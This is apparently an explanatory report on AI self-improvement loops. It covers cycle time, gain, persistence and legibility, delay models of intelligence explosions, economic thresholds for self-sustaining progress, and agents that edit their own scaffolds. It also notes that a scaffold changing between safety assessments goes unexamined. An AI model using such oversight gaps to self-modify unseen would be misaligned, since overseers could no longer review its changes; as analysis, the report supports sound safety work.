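# Feedback loops in AI improvement: how fast they turn, how much they gain and what humans can inspect

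## What an improvement loop is and how loops are compared

An AI improvement loop is a process in which an AI system helps to make AI better, and the better AI then helps with the next improvement. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, though writers disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, others only to one that has fully automated that work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simpler definition, in which a feedback loop exists when a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. By that definition most technologies arguably have feedback loops, and AI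 has had them for a long time.

AI now does a larger share of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. But "AI improving AI" covers such different activities that comparing them requires some defined terms. For example, an agent can rewrite its own instructions in an afternoon, while a chip factory takes years to build.

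### The parts of an AI system

Leading AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. The *weights* are the numbers that set the strength of each connection, and training adjusts them. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

Training has two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. *Post-training* then refines the model. Developers may train it further on examples they have chosen, or use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones, adjusting the model's weights to make desirable outputs more likely.

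A model alone only turns an input into an output. The *scaffold*, or harness, is the instructions, tools, memory and control code around the model that make it an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) compares the model's weights to hands and the scaffold to a workshop. Someone can change the scaffold without changing the weights.

The last part of a loop is the *evaluator*, which scores each candidate change. It may be a test suite, a benchmark, another AI model or a human. If the evaluator is bad, the loop still runs but improves the wrong thing. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement because "better" has no meaning until something scores it.

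### One cycle in six steps

One full cycle runs as follows:

1. Propose a change.
2. Implement it.
3. Test it.
4. Decide whether to keep it.
5. Deploy it.
6. Return: the improved system helps with the next proposal.

*No Second Run* (2026), an account of training a language model from scratch, uses a shorter list of four steps: propose, run, measure and update. The longer list separates the decision from the test and the deployment because a human may do one of these steps while software does the others.

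A small experiment shows all six. In *Self-Harness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several language models a bare scaffold and let each revise it. One model, MiniMax M2.5, worked on 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks where an automatic checker passes or fails each attempt.

The model failed more than half of its attempts. Software sorted the failures by cause and gave a summary to the same model, which proposed several small edits to its scaffold. In one recurring failure, the agent explored files at length and then stopped without producing the required file. Its opening instruction was to begin by "identifying the smallest relevant edit surface". The model proposed replacing this with an instruction to identify the required output, "create an initial version of that artifact as early as possible", and then improve it.

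Implementing this meant changing a few lines in a configuration file. Testing it meant rerunning the agent on "held-in" tasks, whose failures the model had seen, and "held-out" tasks, whose records it had never seen. The held-out tasks guard against edits that work only on familiar problems, and *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that unconstrained editing easily memorises the development tasks. Skipping the rerun is worse, because the editing model can't check whether its changes help. In *Harness-R1* (2026), strong models that edited scaffolds this way made sensible-looking changes, but the gains were unstable and some changes lowered performance.

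The decision followed a fixed rule, which accepted an edit if the number of passes rose in at least one group and fell in neither. Software then deployed the accepted edits by merging them into the scaffold. In the return step, the same model worked under the new scaffold and proposed further edits.

The pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%, with three edits surviving to the end. On the held-out tasks it rose from 40.5% to 61.9%, but the acceptance rule used results on those tasks to choose edits, so they were not an independent test. The weights and the evaluator stayed the same throughout, so the improvement came from the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues measured success at the tasks, not whether the new scaffold also made the model better at proposing edits, which matters a good deal for whether such a loop speeds up.

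### A faster step is not yet a loop

The return step is the easiest to take for granted. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

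That is a huge speedup for one kind of work, but the code is a test piece, and making it faster does not in itself improve the next Claude. The skill becomes part of a loop when it shortens real training runs or lets researchers try more ideas, and the added speed or ideas then lead to a better model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats both steps as open questions. Better performance on general tasks may not help with the particular research activities that hold development back, and more research output may not produce better systems.

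The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. It also expects review to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it. The time saved on implementation would then be spent waiting for a decision.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, the strength of a loop is the product of the strengths of its links. If the strength of one link is close to zero, so is the strength of the loop, however strong the other links are.

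Fast progress alone does not show that an improvement loop is self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that more computing power or more researchers can produce rapid progress without self-amplification, while a self-amplifying process can start too slowly for anyone to notice. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from successive cycles about how much each improvement adds to the next round of research and how much harder further progress has become, which a rising benchmark curve does not provide.

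### Five things to compare

*Cycle time*, or latency, is the time from proposing a change to the moment when its result helps to produce the next change. Burtsev similarly defines the delay in his model from end to end. Cycle time includes all time spent waiting for free chips, test results or approval, so a loop that involves a three-month training run has a cycle time of more than three months.

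*Gain* is the proportional improvement on a stated measure from one cycle. MiniMax M2.5 improved by 28% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, but that figure covers all three surviving edits and may span more than one cycle. The size of a gain depends on both the measure and the starting point. In the same experiment, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B more than doubled its pass rate, from 18.0% to 36.7%, while GLM-5 rose from 46.1% to 57.0%, a gain of 24%. The two models' improvements are much closer in percentage points, at 18.7 and 10.9. All three models also started with a deliberately minimal scaffold, and gains would probably be smaller with one that engineers had already refined.

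*Persistence* is the share of a gain that remains after developers replace or scale up the model it was made for. Chen and colleagues observe that the benefit of revising an answer ends with that episode, whereas scaffold changes accumulate and the effects of training stay in the weights. But a scaffold edit can remain in place and still lose its value. The edits that helped MiniMax M2.5 dealt with that model's habits, and the other two models ended up with different edits. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reported that in data from the cloud company Vercel, a model in use had a half-life of about six weeks. That figure may not hold at other companies, but it suggests that a model-specific fix may be useful only briefly.

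*Legibility* is how much a competent human can learn about what a change does by inspecting the change and its records. Anyone who reads English can follow an instruction to create the output file early. Zhang and colleagues also required each proposal to include a note on the failure it addressed, its expected effect and what it might break. A training run, by contrast, changes a mass of numbers, and researchers still poorly understand how those numbers produce behaviour. People can still misjudge a change written in readable text. *Harness-R1* describes an edit that lowered the success rate even though its reasoning looked plausible.

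The last measure is the *need for human approval*, meaning whether a person must agree before the cycle can continue. The need may be technical, because no automatic evaluator can make the judgement, or come from a rule that reserves the decision for a person. In the scaffold experiment, nobody had to approve individual edits, though people had chosen the tasks, the evaluator and the parts of the scaffold that the model could change. Rules can also fail to cover a fast loop. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, current safety frameworks schedule re-assessments around training events, so a scaffold that changes between assessments goes unexamined.

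### Cycle time and cadence

*Cadence* is how often new versions appear, and it is easy to confuse with cycle time. Suppose a company starts a new version every two months and each version takes eight months to make. Version 1 starts in January and comes out in September, version 2 comes out in November, version 3 the following January, and so on. Each cycle takes eight months, but customers see a new model every two months and might conclude that the company improves its AI through six cycles a year.

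Suppose a company starts a new version of its model every two months, and each version takes eight months to build. Version 1, started in January, can't help build other versions until it is finished in September. Versions 2, 3 and 4 are already under way by then, so version 5 is the first it can help build from the start. Version 5 comes out the following May, when version 9 starts. Over two years of steady releases, the company brings out twelve versions but completes only three generations in which a finished model helped build the next from the start. If it hired more teams and started a version every month, its cadence would double, but its cycle time would still be eight months.

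In a real project, version 1 could still help with the late stages of version 2, such as post-training or testing. An improvement that enters at those stages can therefore complete the loop sooner than one that has to enter at the start. The eight-month cycle time applies to changes that need the whole process.

Actual release dates show a similar gap. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (roughly, "Why do AI models keep coming out?"), found that Anthropic released a flagship model every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days in the second half up to September. OpenAI's interval rose from 46 days to 51. The time between *wholly new* flagships hardly changed for either company. Many of the other releases were cheaper or more specialised versions of an earlier model. Analysts quoted by Sullivan give competition and investors' expectations as reasons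 for releasing often.

### The channels, from fast to slow

A *channel* is a part of AI development that AI can change to make later AI better. Prompts and scaffolds are the fastest, with cycles of minutes to days. Post-training takes hours to months, depending on the size of the change, and pretraining and new training algorithms take months. Chips are the slowest because a new design takes many months to reach production and a new factory takes years.

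The order matches the one in Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which its publisher labels a rough research note. Forethought puts the training of a new leading model at about three months. A one-day scaffold loop could run about ninety times in that period, though the edits might not be useful with the new model.

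## How delay and gain together set the speed of a loop

A fast loop with small gains can improve performance more than a slow loop with large ones. If each cycle improves performance by a proportion g and the gains persist, n cycles multiply performance by (1 + g)^n. A scaffold loop that gained 1% a day would multiply performance by 1.01^90, or about 2.4, in the three months it takes to train a leading model. A training loop that doubled performance over the same three months would gain slightly less.

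Doubling time, which combines the size of the gain with the length of the cycle, is a common way to put both loops on one scale. Ord (2026) warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that it hides differences between loops. A loop that doubles its input every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. The difference hardly matters while gains and cycle times stay constant, but it matters a great deal once each gain affects the size of the next.

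The formula also assumes, generously, that gains persist and do not shrink. Ninety successive gains of 1% from one scaffold would be remarkable. Ord expects an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

### What model replacement does to compounding

Suppose an AI makes k useful changes to its scaffold during the life of each model. Each change has a *log gain* of d, which is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies performance. The log gains of successive changes can be added together, and a log gain of 0.01 is almost exactly a 1% improvement. When a new model arrives, only a share s of the accumulated log gain carries over.

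If S is the total log gain just before one replacement, the total just before the next is sS + kd. This total settles where each replacement destroys exactly as much as the new changes add, which happens at

S = kd / (1 − s)

In an invented example, each model receives 20 changes, each with a log gain of 0.01, and a fifth of the stock survives each replacement. The first model ends with a stock of 0.20, an improvement of 22%. Replacement cuts the stock to 0.04, and the next 20 changes raise it to 0.24, an improvement of 27%. However many generations follow, the final stock can only approach a limit of 0.25, an improvement of about 28%. If the whole stock survived each replacement, performance would grow by about 22% a generation and multiply by 7.4 over ten generations.

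Working faster raises this ceiling but doesn't remove it. With 40 changes per model, performance levels off at 1.65 times its starting point. Making the changes last longer has a larger effect. With the original 20 changes and 90% survival, performance levels off at 7.4 times.

The ceiling limits only the scaffold's contribution, since the new models may be better on their own. A scaffold that becomes useless may have helped researchers train its model's successor, in which case some of its value survives in the new weights. Counting that value requires a model of the loop that includes the effect of better AI on later research.

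### Adding feedback and delay

In the example above, each generation brings the same 20 changes whatever the earlier ones achieved. In a real improvement loop, better AI should make research more productive, while running out of easy ideas makes it less productive. Burtsev compares these two effects and adds the delay between them.

His model tracks an AI system's research capability, x, on a logarithmic scale. It measures how much cheaper a fixed set of tasks has become at a fixed standard of quality, so x rises by about 0.69 when the cost halves. Capability then grows at the rate

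dx/dt = r · f(x(t)) · exp[Φ(x(t − τ))]

The symbols have these meanings:

- **r** is the baseline rate of research, which depends on people, money and computing power.
- **f(x)** is how productive direct research is at capability x. It falls as the easy ideas run out, and **σ** (sigma) is the proportional rate at which it falls. If σ is 2, a rise of 0.01 in x makes research about 2% less productive.
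- **τ** (tau) is the cycle time.
- **Φ** (phi) is the boost that research gets from the capability the AI had reached a time τ ago. Its slope is **g** = χa, and from here on g means this product and no longer the gain per cycle.
- **a** is the recursive gain, or how much a small rise in capability would boost research if nothing got in the way. If a is 6, a rise of 0.01 in x could make later research about 6% more productive.
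- **χ** (chi) is the fraction of that boost, between 0 and 1, that survives the development process. If reviewers or test machines can handle only half of what the AI produces, χ might be 0.5, and the 6% becomes 3%.

Now suppose a laboratory gets slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Call its head start ξ (xi) and its current speed of progress v. The head start slows the laboratory at once, because it has already used some of the easier ideas. It also gives the laboratory a slightly better AI, which speeds up research after the delay τ. For a small head start, the two effects together give

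dξ/dt = −vσ · ξ(t) + vg · ξ(t − τ)

To find out whether the head start grows or fades, assume that it changes as e^(λt), where λ (lambda) is its growth rate. A time τ ago, it was then e^(−λτ) times its present size. Substituting this and cancelling the common factor leaves

λ + vσ = vg · e^(−λτ)

As λ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls. At λ = 0 the left side is vσ and the right side is vg, so the two sides can meet at a positive λ only if g is larger than σ. Burtsev calls the ratio of the two the recursive reproduction number:

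R = g/σ = χa/σ

A head start grows from cycle to cycle if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With the values in the list, a rise of 0.01 in capability makes research 2% less productive and, after the delay, 3% more productive, so R is 1.5.

### The speed limit that delay imposes

R determines whether a head start grows, but not how quickly. Dividing the equation for λ by vσ gives

λ/(vσ) + 1 = R · e^(−λτ)

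As research speeds up, vσ becomes large and the first term shrinks towards zero. What remains is R · e^(−λτ) = 1, and therefore

λ = ln(R)/τ

At best, a head start grows by a factor of R once per cycle. With R = 1.5 and a delay of three months, the growth rate is at most about 1.6 a year, so a head start can become five times as large in twelve months. With a delay of three years, the limit is about 0.14 a year, and the head start grows by at most about 14% in the same time. To match the faster loop, the slower one would need an R of about 130.

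The entries below give λ per year for R = 1.5, found by solving the equation at particular speeds of research. They show how the delay affects λ.

| Research speed (vσ, per year) | No delay | Three-month delay | Three-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.18 | 0.13 |
| Limit at very high speed | none | 1.62 | 0.14 |

Without a delay, making research ten times as fast makes the head start grow ten times as fast. With a three-month delay, the same speedup roughly triples the growth rate, and with a three-year delay it raises the rate by about a quarter. A laboratory with a slow loop therefore gains little from putting more work through it and would do better to shorten the cycle. Burtsev adds that other limits, such as the difficulty of coordinating parallel research, may restrict growth before the delay does.

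### Why growth stays finite

Many mathematical models of self-improving AI leave out the delay. In some of them, capability reaches infinity on a definite date, and Cunningham and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as this outcome. Few if any researchers expect infinite capability in practice, but the date is a sign of how sharply growth could accelerate.

Ord shows that if the cycle time is fixed, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains. Only a finite number of cycles can finish before any given day, and each adds a finite amount. Capability can reach infinity only if cycles shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period. Cycles of one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would all fit into two years, but cycles of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would not fit into any finite period, because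 their sum grows without limit.

If the cycles shrink fast enough, adding the same amount each time is enough for an explosion. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real cycle times could get near zero. One obvious reason is that models need to be retrained from scratch, which Tom Davidson has examined as a possible barrier to an explosion.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a model with a fixed delay. It also shows that, in the long run, the *logarithm* of capability still grows exponentially, at the rate ln(ratio)/delay, where the ratio compares the returns to research labour with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. This rate has the same form as Burtsev's limit because the model's equation, written in terms of the logarithm of capability, is a special case of his.

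Growth of this sort is finite but fast. Li and colleagues give an example with a delay of three months and a ratio of 1.386, taken from estimates for fully automated AI research. The logarithm of capability then doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was already 100 times as good as at the start would be 10,000 times as good about 6.4 months later, and 100 million times as good after another 6.4 months. They offer these numbers to illustrate the mathematics, not as a forecast.

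Ord finds a less extreme path plausible, in which progress first speeds up as AI takes over research and the cycle time falls. Once the cycle time reaches its minimum, growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate, and eventually it levels off. He also points out that the speed of progress is a concern as well as the shape of the curve, since a decade of progress would arrive every year if AI merely made research ten times as fast.

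### Fast progress and self-amplifying progress

The speed v appears in both terms of Burtsev's equation and cancels out of R. If a laboratory doubles its computing power and nothing else changes, it both uses up easy ideas and gets the benefits of better AI twice as fast. Progress speeds up, but the balance between the two effects stays the same, so a laboratory with an R of 0.8 would still have an R of 0.8.

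Whether a new data centre makes a loop self-amplifying depends on how the laboratory uses it. Suppose an AI proposes more experiments than the laboratory can run. Extra chips would let researchers test more of its ideas, raising χ and therefore R. They could also shorten the cycle, which would leave R unchanged but make any growth faster.

Burtsev illustrates the difference between fast and self-amplifying progress by comparing several simulated futures with one in which AI doesn't help with research. He places "artificial general intelligence" halfway to the limit of what current methods can achieve and "artificial superintelligence" 80% of the way there. In the future without AI's help, reaching the first takes 24 years and reaching the second takes 96.

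With weak feedback, R stays below 1, yet the second milestone arrives about 22 years sooner. With somewhat stronger feedback, R briefly rises a little above 1, then falls back before the first milestone. That period, together with the help AI gives before and after it, brings the first milestone forward to about 13 years and the second to about 25. With very strong feedback, the two milestones arrive less than six months apart.

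None of these dates is a prediction. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match an expert survey and the six-month delay because it seemed plausible. Nobody has measured a, χ or σ separately. R also describes a small head start at one moment, while the other quantities barely change. In his simulations, σ rises without limit as research approaches the ceiling of current methods, so R must eventually fall below 1. A new architecture could raise the ceiling and start another episode.

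Even someone with ideal data would need patience. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every useful improvement at the moment it arrives and has to decide, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, whether improvements are arriving at a steady or an accelerating rate. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly how much faster it would become. If each improvement is worth 1%, the observer needs 130 of them. If each one doubles capability, 9 are enough, but in their example those take about 17 months to arrive, by which time only one to three months remain before the explosion. (This test uses a version of their model without a delay, which is why an explosion can happen.)

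Real observers see only model releases, papers and benchmark scores, and they don't know the starting rate or the size of the effect they are looking for. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of observations would be enough to detect it reliably.

### Putting numbers on the loop

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar threshold through economics and try to estimate how close AI is to crossing it. They work with *elasticities*. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. Their main loop has three links:

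1. Better algorithms make AI more capable.
2. More capable AI adds to research effort.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms.

If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more human researchers or computing power. The third elasticity accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, as they have in most industries economists have studied. If the elasticities are constant, the product of the three equals Burtsev's R.

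For the third link, Cunningham and colleagues compare two growth rates. By one estimate, the efficiency of AI algorithms triples every year, so developers need a third as much computing power to train an equally capable model. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the elasticity is about 1.

For the first link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Among past models, each doubling of training compute was associated with a rise of about 4.5 points, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on their capability scale. They assume that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute does.

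They found almost no direct evidence for the second link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be to meet the condition. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is roughly 1, a one-point rise in the index would have to make research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

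Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise the index by 0.065 points. If each point adds 15% to research effort, this gain increases effort by about 1%, which eventually makes algorithms another 1% more efficient. Above that 15% threshold, the second improvement would be larger than the first.

They estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points on a logarithmic scale, that fourfold gain comes to just under 9% a point, which makes the product of the three links about 0.56.

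A loop of that strength would not accelerate by itself, but it would amplify improvements. A 1% improvement would return as 0.56%, then as 0.32%, and so on, adding up to about 2.3%. How long this takes depends on the cycle time, which is not part of the economic condition. Cycle time also affects growth above the threshold. If the product rose to 1.1, Burtsev's limit would allow a head start to grow by up to 46% a year in a three-month loop, but by only about 3% a year in a three-year loop.

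### How firm is the 9%?

The fourfold figure comes from people judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only engineers' work, which is one part of research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would be only 2% to 4% a point.

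The recent figure could also be higher than 9%, because 9% is an average over a period in which AI's usefulness to researchers was probably rising. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold could also be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. That rate would more than double the third elasticity and cut the threshold to about 7%, below their estimate of 9%. But research effort may now be growing much faster than before. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding grew a hundredfold in six months. If this extra effort has not sped up algorithmic progress in proportion, the third elasticity is smaller and the threshold higher.

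Their conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable given the numbers they chose, but changing one input can reverse it. They call their calibration very rough and think the feedback is getting stronger.

Even a reliable figure above 15% would describe only the present. Suppose two programs each use half of the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Reducing that program's computing use to zero would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stop until somebody improved the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so algorithms could improve rapidly while abilities that are harder to test lag behind. Ord objects more generally that measurements over a limited range can't establish whether growth will eventually explode, because returns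 may change outside that range.

The calibration also covers only one loop, and loops can reinforce each other. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and AI can make other AI cheaper to run. In Cunningham and colleagues' wider models, these contributions add together, so the combined loops can pass the threshold even when the main loop alone does not.

Burtsev finds a similar effect between laboratories that learn from each other. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and a further 0.4 from the other's, neither would amplify itself alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. In one of his simulations, laboratories that share improvements freely get from general intelligence to superintelligence in 2.8 years. Rival blocs that put in 50% more effort, but share less and wait twice as long for improvements to return, take about 4.5 years.

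Better estimates would need data that AI companies mostly keep private. Ord suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their cycle times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. Cunningham and colleagues want randomised trials to measure how much each rise in capability adds to researchers' productivity. They also want to know how much laboratories spend on running AI for research, but found almost no public figures.

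## Changing prompts and scaffolds: loops of minutes to days

Prompts and scaffolds have the shortest cycle of any channel because changing them requires no training. A model can write a new instruction in seconds and start using it on the next task. Testing whether the new instruction is better takes up most of the cycle.

### How long a change lasts

These changes all leave the underlying model the same, but some last much longer than others. A revised answer is the most short-lived, because its benefit ends with the task. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes such revision as extra computation rather than learning.

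Session memory lasts a little longer. An agent might keep notes on which approaches have failed and use them until the session ends. A skill, usually a written procedure with some code attached, stays in a library, and the agent can load it in later sessions if it looks relevant. A change to the scaffold itself, such as a better editing tool, affects every later task until someone removes it.

A change that lasts longer isn't necessarily more useful. Chen and colleagues report that on the SkillsBench benchmark, human-written skills raised pass rates by 16.2 points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain. An agent that stores skills without testing them could fill its library with useless ones.

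The drawback of revising answers is that the agent must repeat the extra work on every task. One analysis in the same survey compared 34 ways of using extra computation on an answer. The largest gain was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times as much computation. Without outside feedback, such as a failing test, models also correct their own reasoning poorly and can make a good answer worse.

### The loop step by step

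Systems that search for better prompts or scaffolds differ in their details, but a careful version of the loop runs as follows:

1. Divide the tasks into search tasks, selection tasks and a final holdout. *StarHarness* (2026) uses this three-way split.
2. Run the current scaffold on some search tasks and save a full record of each attempt.
3. Give a model the scaffold, the records of the failures and a history of earlier edits.
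4. Have the model propose an edit to the instructions, tools or control code.
5. Check cheaply that the edited scaffold works at all. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a proposal that fails this check goes back to the model for repair before any full evaluation.
6. Run the edited scaffold on the selection tasks, which the proposing model cannot see.
7. Keep the edit if the score rises by enough. Otherwise discard it, but record the result so that the model doesn't try the same thing again.
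8. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then test the winner once on the holdout.

### GEPA: rewriting prompts

GEPA is a program that improves prompts and changes nothing else. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measures the program's work in *rollouts*, each of which is a complete attempt at a task together with its score. In each cycle, GEPA runs an existing prompt on three training examples. A language model reads the records of those attempts, along with any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message, and writes a new prompt. GEPA tests the new prompt on the same three examples. If the score rises, GEPA adds the prompt to a pool and scores it on a larger validation set of up to 300 examples.

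In one task, a trusted model had to turn a user's private question into a request that an outside model could answer without learning anything private about the user. The short starting prompt scored 82.3 on the validation set. An early rewrite included an instruction to replace names, places and dates with general terms, and scored 91.0. Later versions added more specific rules, such as describing a university course in general words instead of giving its code, and reached 94.7.

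GEPA picks which prompt to revise by drawing at random from those with the top score on at least one validation example, favouring prompts that lead on many. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this raised scores by an average of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when GEPA always revised the prompt with the highest average score. That method tended to get stuck on one strategy.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average test score of GPT-4.1 Mini from 53.0 to 65.2, and all six runs together cost $86. With Qwen3 8B, GEPA raised the average from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 rollouts per benchmark. Reinforcement learning on the same model used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark and reached 48.9, though it did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. Both models were small and are now old, so these scores don't show how much GEPA would improve current models.

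GEPA used most of its rollouts for validation, which only ranks the prompts and gives the model nothing to learn from. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, its 6,871 rollouts were enough for at most 22 full validations of 300 examples each. If each rollout took 30 seconds and 50 ran at once, 4,000 rollouts would take 40 minutes.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that edits itself

The process that writes GEPA's prompts never changes, so a better prompt does not make GEPA better at finding the next one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a coding agent that edits its own code, including the tools it uses for editing. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for real AI agents, so the Darwin Gödel Machine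 tests its changes instead.

It begins with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. In each cycle, a separate model reads the log of a failed attempt and describes one improvement. The agent writes that improvement into a copy of its own code, and the copy takes a coding test. If the copy can still edit code, it joins an archive, even if it scored lower than its parent. About half of the copies could still edit code.

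The program then picks the next parents from the archive at random. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is its test score as a fraction and n is the number of working copies it has already produced. With no copies yet, an agent that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%. Once the better agent has produced nine working copies, the two are about equally likely. The formula favours good agents without letting one of them take over the search.

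After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. It had gained more precise editing tools and a workflow that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best, so part of the improvement came from using more computation on each task. The agent used a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 50% figure is out of date.

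The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Each cycle lasted roughly eight hours, but two ran in parallel, so a new agent appeared about every four hours.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested whether the return step helped by having the original agent make all the edits. The best result was 39%, compared with 50% when improved agents could edit. On a second coding benchmark, Polyglot, the fixed editor reached 28%, while three full runs of the self-editing version averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. This is fairly good evidence that the improved agents were also better at making improvements, which the *Self-Harness* experiment did not measure. It doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating.

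The agent could not change the archive or the rule for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a later system, Hyperagents, that makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, that shortens the cycle by changing its own tools at runtime.

### Meta-Harness: searching over whole scaffolds

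In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used Claude Code, a coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, to propose scaffolds. The agent could rewrite the whole program around another model, including what the program stores and looks up and how it builds each prompt. It could also search a folder containing the code, scores and full records of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026.

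A typical search tested about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds, and Lee and colleagues say a search takes a few hours. That works out at very roughly ten to twenty minutes a round.

On three text-classification datasets, the agent's best scaffold reached 48.6% accuracy on separate test examples, compared with 40.9% for the best scaffold designed by hand. The agent's median candidate scored 34.6% on the search examples when the agent saw only code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw written summaries, and 50.0% when it had the full raw records. The summaries apparently left out the details that explained why a scaffold had failed.

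Lee and colleagues also searched for a scaffold that looks up solved problems while a model works on olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, the scaffold they found raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. It beat an ordinary keyword search by only 1.3 points.

The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is harder to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold passed 76.4% of attempts, while Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built scaffold used as a starting point for the search, passed 74.7%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the difference is about a task and a half. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score.

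### Why testing sets the pace

A cycle takes at least as long as its slowest test task, however many machines run in parallel. Its length also depends on how many test runs are needed to distinguish a small gain from random variation, because a language model may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

Suppose a scaffold passes half of its attempts and an edit would raise its true pass rate to 52%. A developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. If p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates and all runs are independent, the number of runs needed for each version is about

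n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the two error rates. For a rise from 50% to 52%, n is about 9,800, so the comparison needs about 19,600 runs in total.

The table gives the totals for other gains from the same starting point, assuming that each run takes ten minutes and that 100 can run at once. The costs are based on the price Zhang, Hu and colleagues give for SWE-bench, $350 for 60 tasks, or about $5.83 a run.

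| True gain | Total runs | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 770 | 1.3 hours | $4,500 |
| 5 points | 3,100 | 5 hours | $18,000 |
| 2 points | 19,600 | 33 hours | $114,000 |
| 0.5 points | 314,000 | 22 days | $1.8 million |

The last row corresponds to a 1% proportional gain, the same as the daily gain in the earlier example of a scaffold loop that improves for three months. An AI could easily propose an edit that good every day, but under these assumptions a developer would need three weeks to confirm each one. Using more machines would shorten the wait but wouldn't lower the cost.

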